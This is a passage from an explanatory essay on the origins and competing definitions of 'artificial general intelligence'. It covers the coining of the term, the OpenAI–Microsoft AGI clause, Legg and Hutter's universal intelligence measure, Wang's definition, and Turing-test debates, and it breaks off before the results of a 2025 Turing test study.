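The second coining began when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin wanted to publish a book of serious papers on machines that could think at least as broadly as people do. Goertzel had run an AI company called Webmind in New York in the late 1990s, and Pennachin had been its vice-president for research and development. Their working title for the book was "Real AI".

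Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that he knew the title "Real AI" was too controversial. It implied that most people in the field were working on something unreal. In a 2020 interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he explained that he was doing some of that work himself, including applying machine learning to genetic data and detecting the mood of chat messages, and that he considered it real AI of a different kind.

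Goertzel emailed friends to ask for a better title. They considered "broad AI", "wide AI" and "general AI". Pei Wang, who had also worked at Webmind, preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows Chinese word order, but the others thought Americans would read the initials as "gay". Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to Kurzweil's term, "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to existing systems and their makers. Searle had also already given "strong AI" another meaning, so a book with that title would have attracted readers who wanted to argue about the Chinese room.

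The term "artificial general intelligence" benefited from combining two terms that people already knew: "artificial intelligence" and "general intelligence", the psychologists' name for Spearman's *g*. These respectable origins did little to define the new term, since *g* is not a measure of breadth.

The editors' own definition of the term, unlike Gubrud's, required an inner life. Globaia, which collects definitions of AGI, quotes Pennachin and Goertzel as describing a program that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself autonomously, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Gubrud's machine needed none of these as long as it could do its job, such as running a mine.

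### Who thought of it?

In 2011 Goertzel credited the term to Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him at Webmind. In 2020 he was less sure, and said it came from either Legg or Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who contributed a chapter to the book. He added that both might think they had invented it.

Voss remembers a joint decision. He told Intel in a podcast interview that he, Goertzel and Legg had tried various ideas and settled on the title together. He told Earley Information Science that he had coined the term with two other people while brainstorming. His account leaves out Pennachin, one of the two editors, and Wang, who argued unsuccessfully for a different word order.

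The dates also vary. Goertzel wrote "2002 or so" in 2011 and said "2001 or two" in 2020. The Lifeboat Foundation's short biography, *Peter Voss*, dates the coining to 2001, while Voss told Intel that the book was written in 2002. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, Wang to 2006, and *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), a blog post that summarises Voss's version, gives 2007. The copyright date is 2007, but publishers often put the following year on books released in the autumn or winter, so Wang is probably right too. Goertzel is not very reliable about dates. He recalls meeting Gubrud at the second AGI conference in 2010, but that conference was in 2009.

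The emails were private, so the only documents anyone can check are Gubrud's paper, which used the term in 1997, and the book, which had it in its title ten years later. Legg has the best claim to have suggested the term the second time, because Goertzel named him without hesitation in the earlier of his two accounts. Voss's version, in which several people decided on the title, is compatible with this, because someone still had to propose it. The suggestion is usually dated to 2001, which is possible, but no public evidence rules out 2002.

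Who coined the term first may not matter much. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only after his own book was out, and said in 2020 that he was waiting for some Russian to turn up who had published the term in 1953. He thought the phrase was obvious in hindsight. If so, it is more interesting to ask why the term caught on the second time but not the first.

### A field of its own

Goertzel's contributors needed a new name for a kind of AI, while Gubrud's readers, who were interested in nanotechnology and arms control, did not. Pei Wang's online introduction to AGI, which he has kept up since 2007, describes how most of the field had turned to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers who still wanted a general program had no name for their work, because everybody else was using "AI". Wang writes that for many of them, AGI is simply the original AI, with the G added to distinguish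 it from work on specific problems.

The group then held a workshop for about 40 researchers in 2006, started annual conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009, and also founded a society. All of these had "artificial general intelligence" in their names, so anyone who gave a talk, submitted a paper or paid a subscription helped to spread the term. According to Wang, the group organized separately because mainstream AI did not widely accept their view that intelligence should be studied as a whole.

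The participants did not agree on what AGI was or how to build it. This probably helped the term spread, since a society only for people who accepted Pennachin and Goertzel's worries and feelings, or only for people who rejected them, would have been much smaller. Fifty years earlier, McCarthy's name for the Dartmouth workshop had similarly distinguished his subject from neighbouring fields without committing anyone to a definition of intelligence.

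Some better-known researchers also wanted AI to return to broad aims, and Wang notes that calls for general-purpose systems reappeared in mainstream AI between about 2004 and 2007. Nilsson and McCarthy, who were far more eminent than Goertzel's circle, preferred the term "human-level AI". It was as easy to understand as "AGI", but no permanent organisation backed it. It also did not suit people who hoped to build something unlike a human or well beyond one, whereas "AGI" could include those goals.

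Goertzel himself thinks the term spread because everyone knows what AI is, and people with a technical background understand "AGI" at once. He said that it had served its "sociological function", although he had never fully liked it. He thought "artificial" suggested a tool, and he hoped some of these systems would be agents in their own right. He also found "general" too strong, because no real system is equally good at everything, and pointed out that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had collected more than 70 definitions of "intelligence". He would have preferred "synthetic intelligence", a phrase used by his friend Joscha Bach and, earlier, by Haugeland.

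### From the conferences to the companies

Legg brought the term to DeepMind, which he founded in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman after leaving academic research. An article on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website describes a talk Hassabis gave near San Francisco that August. He began to say that he would discuss different approaches to building something, stopped as though he had just realised what he was about to admit, and then said "AGI". The article defines AGI as a program that can perform intellectual tasks as well as a human or better. This definition leaves out the worries and feelings that an earlier one included.

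Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which put a large company behind a goal that a few dozen people had been discussing at workshops. OpenAI's founders wrote of "human-level AI" when they announced the laboratory in December 2015, but their April 2018 charter used "artificial general intelligence". The charter defined the term as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and made it OpenAI's mission to ensure that such systems benefit all of humanity.

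This definition closely resembles Gubrud's, although there is no evidence that OpenAI borrowed from him. Both concern work that people would otherwise do, and neither depends on how the machine thinks or whether it feels. OpenAI sets a higher standard of performance, since its systems must outperform people, while Gubrud's only had to be usable in their place. But Gubrud's systems had to be usable in nearly every phase of an operation, and OpenAI's definition covers only "most" work.

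What counts as "most" work depends on how work is measured, just as the score on Nilsson's employment test depends on whether one counts jobs, workers or tasks. OpenAI's phrase also suggests adding up the monetary value of the work, so that a surgeon's hour would count for more than a cleaner's. The charter does not say which humans the systems must outperform, or whether a machine has to do the physical part of a job. A mission statement can leave these questions open, but they became more awkward when two companies made money depend on the answers.

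### AGI in a contract

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. The word "pre-AGI" mattered because, under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The clause was presumably meant to stop one company from controlling something OpenAI had promised to use for everybody's benefit. It also meant that somebody would have to decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

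| Terms | How to tell whether AGI has arrived | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No published test | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and independent experts verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods |
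| April 2026 | Not mentioned | None of the announced payments or licences |

The test in the 2023 agreement became known in December 2024, when the technology newspaper *The Information* reported on documents OpenAI had given its investors. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

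This test was much easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it barely concerned intelligence. A program that did nothing except design profitable drugs could pass. The imaginary machine Clerk could do every office job in the world and still fail, because competition might keep profits low if ten companies sold equally good Clerks. The test was not completely objective either, because it depended on what the systems were able to earn, and people could disagree about that forecast.

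Microsoft (2025) announced a new arrangement with OpenAI in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Once the panel verified it, Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods at the same time or in 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including those developed after AGI, until 2032.

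These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want the verdict delayed. An outside panel was a sensible remedy, but Microsoft did not say who would sit on it or publish the definition they would use. The panel members would have faced the old questions about which tasks and which people to choose, and a great deal of money would have depended on their answers. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft reported $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the shared revenue. As late as February 2026, the companies said the contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for verifying it had not changed.

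Two months later they abandoned the idea, at least for the payments. Under the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, reads it the same way.

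They are almost certainly right about the revenue. The announcement does not mention the rights to research methods, and the contract is not public, so a verified declaration of AGI could still end those rights before 2030. But the main payments now stop on a set date, which the two companies found easier to use than the mission statement, sum of money and panel of experts they had tried before. The declarations of AGI that people made in September 2026 had no effect on those payments.

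### The case against the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their "north-star goal", the single aim that guides the field. They argue that the word gives a false impression of agreement, and also that a badly specified goal produces bad science. If nobody has said what would qualify as AGI, no experiment can count against a claim to have moved closer to it. Researchers can then describe modest results in impressive terms, as when one group said that a model that linked objects to their visual surroundings showed signs of "imagination".

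Anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object that many definitions of AGI disguise this value judgement as a technical decision. They criticise OpenAI's charter in particular for reducing scientific and social questions to economic value. They see this as a case of researchers adopting a goal because of incentives or luck, without showing that it has enough scientific or social merit. The $100 billion test, which they do not discuss there, is an even clearer case.

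They call a further problem "generality debt", by analogy with technical debt, the shortcuts in software that take more work to fix later. A developer who calls a system general can put off deciding what it is for. Suppose a hospital buys a general assistant and the staff ask it about drug doses. If the developer never decided whether it was a medical tool, nobody may have tested it as one before the staff use it on patients.

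The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a similar point about safety in 2024, arguing that engineers cannot properly test a system that has no defined purpose. They also traced the pursuit of AGI to seven connected ideologies, including transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. Goertzel's recollection that he found several of his contributors through transhumanist circles gives this some support. But a goal's origins do not show whether it is a good one, and the argument about testing does not depend on where the term came from.

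The charge of bad science is strongest when the term is used without a definition. It applies much less when someone specifies the tasks and the people to compare a machine with, as Nilsson did with his list of jobs and Hendrycks and colleagues did with their ten abilities, because a machine can clearly fail those tests. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves exempt "Levels of AGI" from the charge of assuming a consensus because it openly examines the disagreements.

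However, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are also sceptical about turning AGI into a test. They discuss ARC, a set of puzzles designed by the computer scientist François Chollet to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, and suspect that it has become another benchmark on which companies compete for the top score. This puts defenders of AGI in a difficult position, because a vague goal is unscientific and a precise one encourages people to chase scores. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can reply that the problem is having only one goal, and that many specific goals would spread the risk. That is reasonable, but the common goal they suggest in case the field needs one, "supporting and benefiting human beings", is at least as vague as AGI.

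Another reply is that researchers did pursue specific goals in the 1970s and 1980s, and produced useful systems such as DENDRAL and R1, but hardly anyone worked on the common sense that MYCIN lacked, because it was not part of any one application. Goertzel's group needed a name because researchers were no longer expected to pursue breadth. Breadth could still be one goal among several, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who favour a variety of approaches, would object only if everyone judged the other goals by it.

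Wang accepts that there is no consensus on what AGI means. He thinks the different interpretations each have their own value and cannot replace one another, so a claim that someone has achieved AGI is only a personal opinion. His group had added "general" because others had taken over the term "AI", and he complains that this has happened to "AGI" too, since many people, influenced by the media and large companies, now treat it as the same thing as "large language model".

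Since the group's first workshop, critics had been saying that AGI was impossible, too early, dangerous or nothing but hype, and that there was no such thing as general intelligence. Wang and Goertzel answered these objections in their 2007 introduction to the workshop's proceedings. They wrote that to be "general", an AGI needed only the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience", and not the ability to solve every kind of problem.

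## What did early AGI researchers mean by "general"?

Wang and Goertzel had agreed that an AGI needed only the potential to solve any problem, which left open what counts as a problem and how good the solution has to be. Wang's online introduction to the field distinguishes four meanings that people have given to "general":

- An AGI can solve every problem. Critics attack this aim, but Wang says that no AGI researcher has ever proposed it.
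- It can solve every problem that people can solve. Wang thinks this reading is behind many of the current arguments about large language models.
- It can solve every problem that any computer could solve.
- It can try to solve any problem that somebody can express to it, and it may fail.

The people who chose the name AGI together used it for different goals. Legg, who had probably suggested the name, later worked on a definition that covered everything a computer could solve. Wang wanted a machine that tries to solve problems, and Goertzel joined a group that took human abilities as its standard.

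### Every environment a computer could simulate

Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies and chatbots. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' definitions of human intelligence, kept what most of them had in common, and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

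Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The reward is a number.
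- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Rewards let a tester set any goal without explaining it, just as a trainer can teach a dog by rewarding it. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a large one. Climbing and sliding earns about five times as much as resting for two turns. An agent that considers only its next reward will mostly stay at the bottom, so its *V* is low.

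There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests reward this too. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, from the rule 2*k*. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, even though it follows from the rule 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, which also gives the first four numbers.

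Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess has a small weight and the program earns little in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one, because such a program can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised and that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

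Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score. They expected people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for handling sensory information, and they wondered whether people might score rather low compared with some learning algorithms. The formula therefore does not define human-level AI. It defines intelligence purely by capability, regardless of how the agent gets its rewards. Legg and Hutter said they would accept an agent that succeeded by using an absurdly large table of ready-made answers, and that they did not care whether the man in Searle's Chinese room understood anything if the room performed just as well.

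### One bit can change the ranking

Suppose there were only three environments. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in one of them and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each. Their scores depend on how complex the environments are:

| Complexities (*K*) | Weights | Specialist (1, 0, 0) | Generalist (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3 | 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
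| 1, 3, 3 | 1/2, 1/8, 1/8 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The specialist is more intelligent than the generalist if the specialist's favourite environment has a complexity of 1, but less intelligent if the complexity is 2, even though neither agent's behaviour changes.

Such reversals are possible because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Chess takes only a few bits to describe in a language with a built-in command for it. Legg and Hutter therefore had to measure complexity relative to a *reference machine*, which is in effect a choice of programming language. Switching reference machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. This does little harm when predicting a sequence, because it adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. But a 20-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of about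 a million.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change which of two agents was more intelligent. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any program, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. Such a machine gives a very large weight to one environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent does what the chosen program would do, but gives no further reward after the first departure. On a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing is almost the most intelligent agent possible. AIXI can score close to the minimum if it is designed for one machine and scored on another.

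These reference machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter had suggested allowing only simple ones. They expected that replacing one simple machine with another would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Even if so, a machine that is simple to describe in one language may be complicated in another, so someone must still choose the language. An attempt in 2010 to identify natural machines measured how easily each one can simulate the others. Leike and Hutter report that it failed because the calculation has no stable solution. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a paper on prediction, offers what it calls a partial answer: if some machines are especially suitable, they cannot be ones that assign arbitrary weights to other machines.

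The preference for simple environments has also drawn objections. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A machine like Clerk would get hardly any credit for translating contracts and reading X-rays, because those jobs take long programs to describe. The weighting has some justification, since short programs can produce very varied behaviour and an agent would have to be a good learner to succeed in most of them. But the measure is not very informative about the tasks people usually care about. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Expecting the world to be simple may be a sensible way to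 make predictions, but that does not mean success in simple worlds should count for more.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, even after choosing a reference machine. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so calculating it requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs may run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will eventually finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore built a prototype test that samples environments instead of adding up scores across all of them. Legg and Hutter thought an incomputable definition was acceptable as an ideal. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although they can test for only some patterns.

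### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang had proposed a very different definition in 1995. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, still defends it. An intelligent system, by his definition, is one that handles information and can "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". By "insufficient" he means that three conditions hold:

- The system is finite, so it can remember and work out only so much.
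- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and a late answer may be worthless.
- It is open to any task or information that somebody can express to it, including facts that contradict what it believes.

A nurse on a busy ward works under all three conditions. She can treat only one patient at a time, others arrive in the meantime, and some have illnesses she has never seen. Wang thinks minds normally work under these conditions, and that a system that does so cannot rely on procedures that guarantee a correct answer. It can only use its past experience to do as well as it can in the time it has.

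Wang built these conditions into his own program, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System). NARS has no fixed truths. It rates each belief by how well the system's experience supports it, and divides its time among competing tasks according to their priority. When asked a question again, it may reason differently and reach a different answer because its beliefs and priorities have changed.

For Wang, a system has adapted if it draws reasonable lessons from its past, even if the future turns out to be different and the lessons make things worse. Legg and Hutter agreed that intelligence can fail in particular cases. They imagined a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?". For the first twelve notes, the player wins the note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". "Yes" is therefore the intelligent answer for the thirteenth, even though the man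 will shoot the player for saying it this time, which the player has no way of knowing.

Legg and Hutter disagreed with Wang about whether a definition of intelligence should mention limited resources. Legg and Hutter considered any such mention "either superfluous, or wrong". It would be superfluous if every possible machine had limits anyway, and wrong because a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would be no more intelligent than the person, despite its much smaller brain. But Wang did not want to rate a system as more intelligent for having a smaller brain. He thought that a system with enough knowledge and time for all its tasks needs no intelligence, just as nobody needs to be clever to read an answer off a list. If an enormous table of ready-made answers earned high rewards in every environment, it would be extremely intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition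 but not intelligent at all by Wang's.

Wang also objects that in Legg and Hutter's framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This is not quite right, because an environment's responses can depend on everything the agent has done, even though its underlying rules stay the same. For example, climbing the slide changes what happens next.

Wang says that conventional computers have no intelligence, however useful they are, because their abilities are constant. By this definition, which is not about capability in the usual sense, Clerk would have no intelligence if it did all its jobs by fixed procedures, while a four-year-old who could do none of them would have a good deal. Wang admits that fixed procedures are usually simpler and more efficient when conditions don't change, and that neither they nor intelligence would work in a completely unpredictable world.

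*What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) takes a similar view and argues that the ability to learn matters more than the ability to solve any particular problem. When a machine solves a problem, it often turns out that its developers did the difficult part, as Ernst and Newell did when they worked out the moves in the jug puzzle for the General Problem Solver. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin accept much of Wang's definition, but they think success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. This correction is sensible because, without it, a system that adapted constantly but never became much good at anything could still satisfy the definition.

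### Five things to imitate

Wang thought AI researchers disagreed because they were copying different aspects of the human mind. He described people and machines by their inputs, internal states and actions, and asked which of these had to be similar in both. He found five possible targets. Most of the projects in the table are Wang's own examples, some of them from Temple University's *Objective and Strategy*, a web page on the same five targets.

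| Target | What must resemble a person | Projects | Main difficulty, according to Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and actions | Hierarchical Temporal Memory (a model of the brain's cortex), SyNAPSE (brain-like chips) | Some biological details may be impossible or unnecessary to copy |
| Behaviour | Inputs and actions | Turing's test, ChatGPT | Behaviour also depends on human biology and culture |
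| Capability | Solutions to certain problems | Deep Blue, Watson, AlphaGo, expert systems | Nobody can say which problems require intelligence |
| Function | Abilities such as reasoning, learning and planning | Soar | Separately developed functions are hard to combine |
| Principle | The general rule that connects experience to action | AIXI, NARS | One theory may not explain everything about intelligence |

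Some of these placements are debatable. Wang quotes Nilsson's employment test as an example of the capability approach, and ChatGPT might belong there too. Developers train language models on human writing, which suggests the behaviour approach, but judge them largely by the problems they can solve.

Wang thinks the five targets would lead researchers to build different things, not parts of one whole. He compares the targets to views of Mount Lu, which a poem by Su Shi describes as "a range" when seen from the front and "a cliff from the side". Someone who built a copy of each view would end up with different objects. Similarly, a perfect simulation of a brain might not behave like a person, because a person's behaviour also depends on a body and a lifetime of experience.

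The table also makes the contrast between capability and process less clear. AIXI and NARS do not resemble people in any detail, but their designers wanted them to follow a rule that people also follow, at least approximately. Whether such a machine is human-like depends on how general a description of human thinking one accepts. Wang orders his targets from the most detailed description of the mind to the most general, and a machine could match a person at one level but not at another.

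### Growing up as a roadmap

Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments" (quoted by Legg and Hutter). In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later book, Wang and Goertzel described AGI as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, including the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. But Goertzel also thought that generality comes in degrees, and at the 2010 AGI conference he proposed a way to measure it separately from a system's intelligence.

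His measure used entropy, which is greatest when an agent's success is evenly spread. A simplified version divides each of the agent's scores by their total to get shares *p*ᵢ, then calculates −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. The specialist that scored 1, 0 and 0 has a generality of 0, and the generalist that scored 0.6 three times has about 1.58. An agent that scored 0.1 three times would also get about 1.58, since it is just as general but much less capable.

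Goertzel's practical test for AGI used a human standard. According to MIRI, he said in 2012 that he would accept a robot as an AGI when it could enrol at a university, take classes as people do, and get its degree. A robot could pass this demanding test without being able to change a tyre or look after a baby.

Goertzel and eleven coauthors also wrote a roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. They defined the goal as systems with the broad range of general intelligence found in humans. They adopted Nilsson's aim of an educable system that could learn any of the jobs people do, and added that it should not need reprogramming for a new task. They complained that adapting Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, to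 insurance work would take extensive reprogramming, which they compared to performing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task.

The workshop's participants had no common starting point for their roadmap, so they used human development from birth to adulthood. One axis of their map follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages. Infants learn to perceive and move, young children learn to represent things in words and pictures, older children learn to reason about classes and numbers, and adolescents learn to reason about hypothetical cases. The other axis, based on the work of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, covers what a child gains from other people, such as speech, help with tasks that are slightly too hard, and tools like books and calculators.

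Adams and colleagues placed seven test scenarios on the map, including these:

- A system learns to play a wide range of video games, some of which its developers have never seen. It receives only the picture, the sound and the score, and has no access to the games' code.
- A robot or a simulated child attends a preschool with blocks, balls and people to talk to, and takes versions of the tests that psychologists give to young children.
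- A system works through the school reading curriculum, from picture books to judging whether an author has been fair.

Adams and colleagues did not require a machine to develop abilities in the same order as a child. Robotics researchers usually wanted to start with perception and movement, while those who worked on logic started with language and reasoning, and a fixed order would have favoured one group. They also said that a preschool machine should not imitate a child exactly. Their standard was therefore mainly human-level capability, but their list of important abilities also included altruism, empathy, expressing emotion and delaying gratification. Most founders of AI had left these out, and a machine might do any job on Nilsson's list without some of them. Adams and colleagues called their list intuitive and did not claim it was complete.

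They also explained why Legg and Hutter's formula could not serve as their goal. Human intelligence is much more general than Deep Blue's, but not completely general like AIXI's. It works best in the kinds of environments people develop in, and nobody had found a good way to describe those environments mathematically.

### Are people general?

Yampolskiy goes further and defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By this definition people are not general, because machines can learn some things that people cannot. For example, some AI programs can work out a password from the sound of typing, or detect from a photograph of the retina whether somebody smokes. Yampolskiy argues that no unaided person could learn to do these things, and that having a pocket calculator would not help much.

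He also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in a random order. The brain would still receive the same information, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The human visual system relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. A learning program without that assumption built in would do exactly as well with the scrambled picture as with the original.

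François Chollet, the designer of the ARC puzzles, gave Yampolskiy another example. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of cities, but when asked to find the longest route, they do worse than a trivial rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited city.

These examples show that people have specialised minds. But no agent can do well at every possible problem if all problems count equally. For every environment where a given way of learning does well, there is another where it does badly, and the gains and losses cancel out across all of them. Mathematicians call this the no free lunch theorem. "General" therefore only makes sense relative to a choice of which problems matter. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to problems with short descriptions, and Adams and colleagues chose problems that people face. Yampolskiy's standard, everything that any agent could learn,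 is much harder to meet, and it is not obvious that any single machine of limited size could do so.

Under Yampolskiy's definition, a human-level machine is not yet an AGI, and an AGI could do things that no person could ever learn. He concludes that AGI is the same as superintelligence, and that this settles the debate about how quickly AI would go from AGI to superintelligence. It does not settle it, because the debate is about how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to a far more capable one, and calling the second machine an AGI doesn't change how long that would take.

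Wang defines intelligence differently and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He agrees that if intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines will surpass people, since their set keeps growing while ours stays roughly the same. But if intelligence is a principle, he argues, a machine that follows it fully might be faster and know more than people, but it would not have a higher kind of intelligence that we could never comprehend. Both arguments depend heavily on the chosen definition of intelligence.

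Most companies and journalists use "general" to mean roughly the human range, so for them AGI and human-level AI are nearly the same. That usage is reasonable as long as it is clear that the range comes from people, not from the nature of problems. LeCun prefers to avoid the word, and says there may be human-level AI but no such thing as AGI.

### An artificial scientist

In a 2025 overview of the field, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett followed Wang in defining intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and described an AGI as an artificial scientist. Such a machine would have to decide which questions are worth asking, plan and carry out experiments, learn what causes what, and balance seeking new knowledge against using what it already knows. Bennett thinks this requires autonomy and motives, though a motive can be as minimal as a preference for one result over another.

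Bennett also rejects the idea that the simplest hypothesis is the best. How simple a hypothesis looks depends on the language used to express it, as Leike and Hutter's results about reference machines illustrate. He prefers the "weakest" hypothesis, the one that fits the evidence while ruling out as little else as possible. In experiments on binary arithmetic published in 2023, programs that chose the weakest hypothesis generalised correctly between 1.1 and 5 times as often as programs that chose the shortest. The problems were small, so the results do not show that the same preference would help a machine doing research.

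The artificial scientist adds a recognisable kind of success to Wang's definition. Discoveries are easier to check than adaptation in general, and a machine that only repeated what its makers already knew would clearly fail. But the standard is high if it means doing the work of professional scientists, because most people have never designed an experiment. If it only means finding things out by trying them, a toddler meets it by repeatedly dropping a spoon to see what happens.

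## What happened when machines were tested against these definitions?

People argued for decades about what passing Turing's imitation game would prove before any machine came close to passing it. The philosopher Ned Block thought a machine could pass without being intelligent at all, while the cognitive scientist Robert French thought a highly intelligent machine could still be certain to fail.

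### Block's machine and French's questions

Shannon and McCarthy objected in 1956 that a machine could pass Turing's test by looking up ready-made answers. In 1981 Block described how such a machine might work. Programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. It does the same after each later remark, matching the whole conversation so far. Block thought this machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. His condition is much weaker than a full process definition, because he did not require the machine to think as people do.

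Nobody could build Block's machine. If a judge can choose among *M* sensible remarks at each turn, the machine needs a stored reply to each of the *Mⁿ* possible sequences of *n* remarks. With a million possible remarks, four turns require 10²⁴ replies and fifty turns require 10³⁰⁰, whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block thought the size was irrelevant because a definition of intelligence has to hold for every possible machine. That is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence as passing the test, but Turing had not defined it that way. Passing is stronger evidence of intelligence than Block's example suggests. A program small enough to build can't store all those conversations, so if it can converse sensibly with judges who may say anything, it must be working out at least some of its replies.

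French argued in 1990 that only a being that had experienced the world as people do could pass a thorough Turing test. For example, an interrogator could ask both players to rate "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, and then as the surname of a glamorous film star. The word is made up, but most people would presumably prefer it for the bear because of associations they have unconsciously picked up over a lifetime. The interrogator could survey a sample of people in advance and see which player's ratings were further from theirs. French concluded that the test tests for human intelligence, not intelligence in general.

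French assumed that a machine could get these associations only by living as a person does. Language models have since made this less plausible, because they learn from human writing, which contains many of the associations. In 2012, French acknowledged that a machine with access to vast recordings of human life might be able to answer his questions.

### A machine passes

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to exchange text messages with a person and a program on a split screen. Both tried to seem human, and the interrogator then had to decide which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

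The programs were three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. Two of the models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1-405B, were tested with two sets of instructions. One set mainly told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background information. The other added the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves off full stops and does not know much. The software delayed each reply by about a third of a second per character to imitate typing.

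The table shows how often interrogators picked the program as the human.

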